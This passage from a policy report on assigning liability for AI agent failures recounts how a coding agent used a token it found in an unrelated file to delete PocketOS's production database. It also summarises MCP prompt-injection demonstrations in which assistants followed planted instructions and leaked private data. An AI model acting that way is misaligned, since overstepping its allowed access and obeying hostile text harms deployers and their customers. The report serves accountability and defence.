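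The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send one deletion command to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to control Railway's services. The volume held the live database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

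The agent wrote the command itself and sent it directly to Railway. Railway had promoted its MCP server the day before, but the agent didn't use it, so the case isn't evidence of a fault in the protocol. It is relevant here because responsibility was divided among separate companies, as it often is with MCP. Anthropic supplied the model, Anysphere made the host, Railway ran the underlying service and PocketOS deployed the agent.

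The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane helped his customers rebuild the data from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday, he announced that Railway had recovered everything. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes from when they got in touch. Crane says he first alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so that figure leaves out most of the weekend.

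Railway then gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its API, as they already had on its website. Until that week, API deletions had taken effect at once. Abdelwahab explained the change on the company's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers choose a token's permissions. Abdelwahab added that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the agent's command had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

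Another customer had lost a volume through the same API on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum, that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, which may have helped him get a better answer.

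### Whom did each party blame?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised protections against destructive actions, and he said both its built-in instructions and PocketOS's own rules should have prevented the deletion. He called Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they affected all its customers. The API required no confirmation, the ordinary backups were stored in the same volume as the data, and the token's permissions were far too broad. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article.

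He also accepted some blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes him telling a critic, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." When other critics complained that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he replied that the agent had found the access on its own, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API. This wording attributes both the agent and the token to the customer. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to pick, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

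Crane claimed that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab's list shows that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but it includes no ordinary token limited to managing domains. A token restricted to the staging environment would have protected the live database, but one restricted to the live project might not have, so each man seems partly right.

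Neither Anysphere nor Anthropic appears to have given a public account. ABC News asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported no statement from either, so the public doesn't know why Cursor's advertised protections didn't stop the command. Crane published the model's explanation, in which it "confessed" to guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model can produce such text without understanding what it did.

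Some outside commentators put less blame on the AI. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database*, a commentary by a software engineer, describes AI as amplifying ordinary weaknesses, in this case a token that was too powerful, didn't expire and sat in a file the agent could read. The engineer rejects Crane's demand for a confirmation step, arguing that APIs exist so programs can act without a person and that customers who want a human check have to build one. He would rather run agents in a sandbox where they can't see such files. A columnist at TechCentral.ie criticized Crane more harshly, for creating a token whose powers he had never understood.

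PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping the token somewhere else, Anysphere could have blocked the command, and a more careful model would have stopped to ask. But Railway could probably have prevented it most easily, since it had already built the 48-hour delay for its website and could extend it to every customer at once. It is therefore odd that Railway is so hard to find in the public records of the case.

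### Two databases, two sets of fields

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Its editors group reports of the same event into one numbered incident. *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of the AI system, and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. The harmed parties are PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses. Railway is not listed as a company in any of these fields, and only its API appears, among the "implicated systems".

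*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a developer as whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the implicated AI technology, and a deployer as whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system. Railway fits neither definition well because its deletion command is ordinary software. An editor could argue that Railway supplied part of the AI system, which under the guide can include tools and workflows, but calling a hosting company an AI developer would stretch the term.

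The fields affect any count of incidents by company. A count by developer will include one more incident for Anthropic and none for Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Entity exploration and curation* describes a graph with the same gap, because it connects only developers, deployers and alleged victims.

A company's role can also change from one incident to the next. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as a developer in the PocketOS case but as a deployer in a 2025 case, in which its support chatbot invented a login policy. Under the October 2026 guide, which is newer than the PocketOS incident, Cursor strictly belongs among the implicated systems rather than in the developer field, because it is a product made by Anysphere.

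The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor in which software collects news articles and a language model summarises and categorises them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has categories for industry, affected groups, type of harm, business function and the AI system's task. It has none for developers, deployers or suppliers, so readers learn of these parties only if the summary mentions them.

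| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entry | Editors, with some machine-made labels | A language model |
| Anthropic | Developer | Named in the summary |
| Anysphere and Cursor | Developers; Cursor is also an implicated system | Cursor named in the summary |
| PocketOS | Deployer and harmed party | Harmed business |
| Railway | Only its API, as an implicated system | Not mentioned |
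| Main cause | "AI", according to a machine-made label | The agent's "autonomous decision" |

The OECD entry lists real estate as one of the industries, presumably because the articles mentioned "rental" software. Its summary leaves out the recovery. According to a notice on the page, the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

Heavy news coverage can also be mistaken for confirmation, since ten articles may all repeat one post on X. Under OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event gets the most common classification among its articles, so if two out of three describe a hazard rather than an incident, the event is classified as a hazard.

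### Why an entry is not a finding of fault

Atherton and McGregor describe their database as a record of publicly documented allegations. An AI system is "implicated" if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. More than one cause can meet this test. The PocketOS deletion also probably wouldn't have happened without the stored token, and probably wouldn't have done the same harm if Railway had delayed it. The guide warns editors that "implicated" doesn't mean that the system was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

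An entry can rest on little evidence. The database attached three news reports to the PocketOS incident, and at least two of them mostly retell Crane's post. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), one of the three, appeared before Railway had recovered the data. No investigator compared the logs, and the companies didn't get the hearing a court would give them. If Crane sued, an American court would normally treat the entry as hearsay and wouldn't accept it as proof of what happened.

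Entries can still have practical effects. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident reports. An insurer that relied only on the developer field might charge an AI company more for a failure that the company's supplier could have prevented, and learn nothing about the supplier.

### Where would a tool server appear?

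Two well-known cases from 2025 involved MCP servers. In one, the security company Invariant Labs showed in May that an outsider could plant instructions in a public discussion on GitHub. When a user had an AI assistant read that discussion through GitHub's official MCP server, the assistant followed the instructions and copied information from the user's private projects to a public one. Invariant Labs attributed the problem to how the whole agent system was put together, not to faulty code in the server, and argued that GitHub couldn't fix it alone.

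The security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar weakness with Supabase's MCP server that summer. It hid instructions in a message to a customer support desk. A developer's assistant, which had unrestricted access to the database, read the message and copied private records to where the sender could see them. Supabase added warnings around the data its server returns and advised customers to use read-only access and keep agents away from live data.

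Both companies used test accounts, so nobody lost anything. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, a demonstration like this is normally an "issue" and doesn't get an incident number. If a criminal used the same method on a real company, it would be an incident. The model provider and host maker would be the developers, the attacked company the deployer, and the MCP server an implicated system. GitHub or Supabase would probably have no role of its own, much like Railway.

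An incident caused entirely by a tool server may not qualify for the database. The guide excludes data exposures that result from conventional access controls when no AI component caused them. Asana's 2025 leak, described earlier, may fall under this exclusion because an ordinary software bug exposed the organisations' data. The exclusion is reasonable for a database about AI, but it is likely to make the database undercount failures on the server side of the protocol.

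The payment case would qualify, because the agent made the payment. In variant A, where the invoice server returned the wrong account number, the AI company and the software company would be listed as developers, the wholesaler as the deployer, and the invoice server as an implicated system. The volunteer would not be listed. In variant B, where the model chose the wrong number, all the fields would be the same. A reader could learn that the cause was different only from the written description, and only if the news reports had got it right.

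### Who must report an incident?

The databases depend on what journalists and companies choose to publish. Some laws require reports, but mostly from the makers of AI.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, with shorter limits for the worst cases |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
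| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Usually 15 days |

Article 73 covers "serious incidents", which are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement.

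The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it can't change the system in a way that might affect a later study of the causes, because a quick repair could destroy evidence. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

In practice, these duties start with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. Lawmakers did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it appears to have nothing to apply to until the Act's definition of high-risk systems takes effect.

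If the CV parser in the hotel group's recruitment agent ignored foreign degrees and the resulting shortlists broke discrimination law, the hotel group would have to report this as the AI Act provider. It would be reporting a failure of its own system, and if it didn't report, no outside supplier would have a duty to. The volunteer who wrote the parser would have no duty to report, even after learning of the bug. Neither a coding agent like the one at PocketOS nor the payment agent is on the high-risk list, so Article 73 wouldn't have required a report about either, even if everyone involved had been in Europe.

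The White House's October 2026 demand for incident reports is also aimed at AI firms. Stanciuc reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force said it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but gives neither a deadline nor a definition of an incident. The demand clearly covers Anthropic and arguably Anysphere. It is hard to read it as covering Railway, and even harder to read it as covering an unpaid server author.

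### Post-mortems without blame

Software companies usually investigate their own failures in a "post-mortem", a written account of what happened and what they will change. Many follow the "blameless" approach that the engineer John Allspaw described at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012. Investigators assume people acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for the conditions that let a mistake cause harm. The reasoning is that engineers who fear punishment will hide the details others need to prevent a repeat.

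For example, the timeline in *Incident Report* (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025), Railway's own post about a December 2025 outage, records that "engineers" merged a change to a database but doesn't name them. The O'Reilly commentary on PocketOS takes a similar attitude, praising Crane for writing about the failure and criticising the people who mocked him and Railway.

This approach works less well between companies. Railway pays for the repair whichever of its engineers made the change, but when PocketOS is also involved, the explanation may determine which company pays. Crane had already contacted a lawyer when he published his explanation. He also couldn't inspect Railway's code, and Railway couldn't see what Cursor had sent to the model. The four companies don't appear to have published a joint account.

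Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use a company's later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect. A claimant therefore couldn't use Railway's new 48-hour delay against it in that way. The rule doesn't protect Abdelwahab's description of how the API worked before the change, so a cautious lawyer might have advised him to write less.

Aviation separates learning from blame more firmly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) mentions it as a field where incident reporting is common. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and names a probable cause, but claimants can't use its reports in lawsuits for damages. AI agents have no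 equivalent investigator, and the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in suggests that companies and authorities don't agree on which incidents the public should hear about.

### Reports designed for agents

The OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* so that countries can collect comparable information. OECD staff say the framework's designers studied four sources, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own monitor and an international portal of product recalls. The framework covers all kinds of AI incidents, so it isn't tailored to agents that act through other companies' software.

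*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an agent's failure into three groups: the system itself, such as its training; the context it works in, such as planted instructions or the tools available; and errors in how the agent interprets a situation or plans its actions. The paper recommends that incident reports draw on activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used, and that developers and deployers keep further details for investigators who ask for them.

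For PocketOS, such a report would include the token's permissions, the file where the agent found it, Railway's rules for deleting a volume and the state of Cursor's protections at the time. The report would name Railway without anyone having to call it an AI developer or declare it at fault. The main difficulty is getting the information, since Anysphere and Anthropic hold much of it and no law clearly required either to publish it.

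In the payment case, the report would include the version of the invoice server and the account number it returned, so variants A and B would no longer look the same.

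## Which reforms would assign responsibility more clearly?

A fuller incident report would show that the invoice server returned the wrong account number, but it wouldn't settle who pays. Payment card companies addressed a similar problem by adding a rule about who bears losses to the contracts that accompany a technical standard.

### How card networks moved fraud losses

Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit of it in an American shop. Shops therefore had little reason to buy terminals that read chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes.

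The main card networks changed their rules on 1 October 2015. If the card had a chip and the shop's terminal could read only the stripe, the loss moved to the shop's bank, which normally passed it on to the shop. If the issuing bank hadn't put a chip on the card, it kept the loss. Visa and Mastercard had made a similar change in Europe in 2005. American petrol stations had until April 2021, because fuel pumps are expensive to replace.

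Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American shops with chip terminals was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. But Federal Reserve figures show that much of the fraud moved elsewhere. In-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose, though some of the online increase would probably have happened anyway.

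The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to prove carelessness. They only have to check whether the card and the terminal used chips. Its weakness is that the networks wrote it and the shops had to accept it. Some shops had bought chip terminals but couldn't use them until they were certified, and had to pay for fraud in the meantime. They sued, and in 2025 Visa and Mastercard agreed to pay about $200 million to settle. But a network can correct such a rule faster than a legislature. In 2016, for example, Visa stopped banks from passing counterfeit losses below $25 on to shops.

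### Signed mandates for agents that buy things

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, produces evidence that could be used to apply similar rules. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two "mandates", digitally signed records of what an agent may do. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. A cryptographic fingerprint ties both to an offer that the merchant has signed.

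If the user is present, they approve the final purchase on a screen that doesn't depend on a language model. If not, they sign limits in advance, such as two concert tickets for at most $1,000, and the agent later signs the actual purchase with its own key. The merchant and payment companies must use ordinary code to check the purchase against the limits, because a language model might misread them.

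An earlier version of AP2 works through some disputes. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves them, the signed cart shows the user's approval. If the agent exceeds the budget without asking, the purchase visibly conflicts with the user's limits. That version also says each payment network will write its own liability contracts, and the current version leaves dispute resolution out of scope. AP2 therefore supplies the equivalent of the chip but not the rule about who pays.

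Payment companies are still working on the rest. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets login standards, announced in April that it would base standards for agent payments on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard design. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of agents and are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. But a bank may still see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference in November.

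AP2 is designed for purchases, so it would have to be adapted for the payment case. If the supplier signed its invoice, including its account number, and the wholesaler's bank checked each payment against the signed invoice, the bank would reject the wrong account number in both variant A and variant B. This would prevent the loss instead of assigning it, but every supplier would have to start signing invoices.

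*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), points out that an AP2 mandate limits how much an agent can lose, but AP2 can't check the quality of the work, hold the money until the work is finished, or reverse a payment. Card networks already have refund procedures that can fill part of this gap, but ordinary bank transfers mostly lack them.

### Could other tools have loss rules?

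The card networks' approach depends on a few conditions that MCP doesn't meet. Contracts link every bank and shop in the system to the network, the amount in dispute is known, and the precaution is easy to observe. By contrast, anyone can use MCP without joining anything, and the loss from a deleted database has no set value.

A company that runs a directory of tool servers could create the missing contracts by making host makers and server operators accept a loss rule as a condition of joining. For tools that delete data, the rule might look like this:

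| Does the server label the tool as destructive? | Does the host get the user's confirmation? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Server operator |
| Yes | No | Host maker |
| Yes | Yes | Deployer |

MCP already has optional labels for this purpose, but many are missing, and a rule like this would give server operators a reason to add them. The directory could cap each claim, for example at 100,000 euros, so that a small operator wouldn't risk bankruptcy over one customer's archive.

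The rule would do little for failures that no simple precaution prevents. In variant A, the wholesaler would still lose its 40,000 euros even if the bank labeled its payment tool correctly and the host got the employee's approval. Unpaid authors would probably stay out of the scheme, but it would still help deployers see which servers came with someone's promise to pay.

### What Singapore suggests for each party

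Singapore's government instead advises deployers on what to arrange for themselves. It launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the government agency that wrote the framework, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, not law. IMDA says organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy.

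| Party | What IMDA suggests |
|---|---|
| Deployer's leaders | Decide what agents may do and which data they may use |
| Deployer's product team | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it |
| Deployer's security team | Set minimum safeguards and test them against attacks |
| Users | Attend training, follow the rules and report faults |
| Tool suppliers and other outside companies | Accept whatever terms and controls the deployer obtains from them |

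IMDA lists "tooling providers" as a separate group in the supply chain and gives MCP as an example, but it directs its recommendations mainly at their customers. It says deployers should settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts, and ask for access keys with limited permissions and for logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, IMDA suggests finding an alternative, building the tool in-house or giving the agent less to do.

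In one of its case studies, Dayos, an automation company, limited what its agent could do by scoring each type of internal IT request on how much harm a mistake would cause, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Payments to new accounts would belong in one of the two stricter groups, since IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that should need human approval.

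Under this approach the deployer pays for the precautions and, unless its contracts say otherwise, for the losses. That is hard on a company like the wholesaler, which has little bargaining power. Standard terms, such as those the EU's AI Office may publish, could reduce the work of contracting, but suppliers could still refuse them. IMDA's advice is still useful to the wholesaler, because it doesn't need anybody's agreement to refuse to connect an untested program to its bank account.

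### Stopping liability partway down a chain

Tomašev and colleagues describe MCP as "agnostic to liability" because it carries requests without settling who is responsible for the result. They start from ordinary subcontracting. If A hires B and B hires C, B is liable to A for C's mistakes and can then claim against C.

This becomes impractical when a chain has many links, so they propose "liability firebreaks". At these points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, which in effect insures the user, or stop and ask a person for new authority. Since software has no money, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability.

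In the payment case, a firebreak could sit just before the bank transfer. The software company would either guarantee the payment, including the volunteer's part in it, or have the host stop and ask the wholesaler for approval. With a fee of 12,000 euros a year, the company would almost certainly have the host ask. An employee would then approve a wrong number that looks right, as in variant A, and the wholesaler would still bear the loss.

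Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has little real control and is there mainly to take the blame. They also note that people stop paying attention when a system prompts them too often. A firebreak would protect deployers better if the second option were available only when the person had enough information to judge the request, such as the original invoice alongside the account number.

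The paper also suggests that agents put up money before starting work and lose it if they fail. In its sample bid, an agent offers to do a job for 5 digital dollars and stakes 0.50. A stake of a tenth of the price might discourage careless bids but would compensate hardly anyone. A stake large enough to cover 40,000 euros would exclude the volunteer and most small companies. The paper is a design proposal with no experiments, so nobody knows yet how companies would respond to either idea.

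### Carrying legal authority with each call

A valid access token shows a bank that an agent can make a payment, but not who gave the agent that authority or whether they were allowed to. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call the resulting uncertainty about who is responsible the "legal attribution gap". They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which goes beyond verifying each agent's identity.

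Under AULA, a company would register its agent and link it to an identified person or company responsible for it. The agent would carry "smart legal instruments", documents that state its authority and that software can check before each action. The instruments could also refer to the law that applies at that moment. The company could revoke the agent's authority centrally.

The wholesaler's instrument might allow payments of up to 10,000 euros to accounts in its supplier records and require the finance director's approval for anything else. Software would block the 40,000-euro payment until the director approved it. In variants A and B, the account would fail the check even after the director's approval. In variant C, the registry would show who had removed the approval rule. Governments would have to set up an independent registry, and companies would pay to write the instruments and connect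 their systems.

Much of the law is hard to reduce to such checks. Software can test whether a payment exceeds 10,000 euros, but "reasonable care" depends on circumstances that people argue about afterwards. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, remaining liability under judge-made law and participants outside the framework among AULA's limits, and they leave practical testing as an open question. A more modest version seems achievable, with machine-readable limits on money, recipients and dates, and courts still deciding the rest. It would still miss mistakes within those limits, such as paying the right supplier twice.

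### What will insurers cover?

Blycha and colleagues also warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Insurance can replace a rare large loss with a regular payment, but it doesn't determine who was at fault.

Some insurers have been excluding AI-related claims from their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they wouldn't have paid for the wholesaler's loss even without the exclusion. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. An exclusion like that would matter more in the payment case,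 because the software company would rely on its professional liability policy if the wholesaler sued.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for AI products that perform worse than expected. Such a policy may not cover a rare error that was there from the start, because a server that has always got one payment in 10,000 wrong hasn't become any worse.

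The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with a certificate called AIUC-1. To get the certificate, a company must pass an audit and technical tests of its agent. Among other things, it must restrict unsafe tool calls and have an outside party test those calls. A business that both writes the standard and sells the insurance might be tempted to certify too many customers, but the insurers behind it have a reason to object because they pay the claims.

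The earlier figures show how a premium could encourage precautions. The wholesaler expects to lose 8,000 euros a year to the bug in variant A. If the insurer adds 40% for its costs and profit, the premium is 11,200 euros. Now suppose the software company adds its check of account numbers for 2,500 euros, and the check misses a fifth of the errors. The expected loss falls to 1,600 euros and the premium to 2,240, so the check and the insurance together cost

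2,500 + 2,240 = 4,740 euros,

which is less than half as much. The insurer has to know the error rate to offer this discount, so it would want test results and logs.

After paying the wholesaler, the insurer can usually take over the wholesaler's claims against the other parties. The insurer has lawyers and experience, but it gets no better rights than the wholesaler had, so the software company's liability cap and the volunteer's licence would still restrict those claims.

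Insurers' biggest difficulty is that many customers may have losses at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, but a fault in one popular model or tool server could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers can limit what they pay for a single event or pass some of the risk to reinsurers. Both make the cover smaller or more expensive, and deployers would bear any losses it doesn't cover.

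### Should one party answer for everyone?

A legislature could make one company compensate the victim in full and leave it to recover money from the others, or make each party pay only for its own share of the fault. Apart from the trouble of collecting, the two rules give the same result unless someone can't pay.

Suppose that in variant A a court puts 50% of the fault on the volunteer, who wrote the bug, and 30% on the software company, which could have compared the account number with the supplier records. The court puts the remaining 20% on the wholesaler for connecting an untested program to its bank. Suppose also that a new law overrides the contracts, the licence and the rule against recovering purely financial losses. The volunteer owes 20,000 euros but has only 2,000, so 18,000 euros of that share go unpaid.

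| Rule | Wholesaler bears (euros) | Software company bears (euros) | Volunteer bears (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays its own share | 26,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Software company answers for all but the wholesaler's share | 8,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Wholesaler and software company divide the missing money in proportion to their fault | 15,200 | 22,800 | 2,000 |

The volunteer pays 2,000 euros under every rule. The rules differ only in who bears the risk that the volunteer can't pay. Some American states use a version of the compromise in the last row.

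The rule also affects whether the software company adds its check, which costs 2,500 euros. If the company pays only its own share of a loss that happens about once every five years, it expects to lose 12,000 ÷ 5 = 2,400 euros a year on this customer, so on these figures it wouldn't add the check. If it must also cover the volunteer's share, it expects to lose 6,000 euros a year, and under the compromise it expects to lose 4,560. Either amount gives it enough reason to add the check.

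The software company could fairly object that it would be paying for a stranger's mistake, and it might block every server it hasn't tested. A narrower law could make it responsible only for servers that it supplies, lists in its own directory or presents as part of its product. Customers could still connect other servers at their own risk. The law would then not cover the volunteer's server, and the first row of the table would again describe the wholesaler's position.

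British law uses a single-party rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim from whoever else was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This works partly because drivers must have insurance, so someone can almost always pay. Under a single-party rule for agents without compulsory insurance, the victim's compensation would depend on whether one company could pay.

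A reform that holds a single party responsible must also specify which one. When an agent harms an outsider, the deployer is the easiest party for the outsider to find. When the deployer itself suffers the loss, the host maker is the more natural choice. The pending bills in the US Congress focus on developers, operators and deployers, and don't clearly settle how to divide any share of the damages that a tool author doesn't pay.

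Srinivasan suggests three options for agents from several companies: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. In the payment case, the presumption would apply to the software company, giving it a strong reason to keep the host's log, which could clear it. In variant A, however, the log would implicate the volunteer. If that were enough to defeat the presumption, the wholesaler would have excellent evidence but could recover little, because the volunteer has only 2,000 euros.
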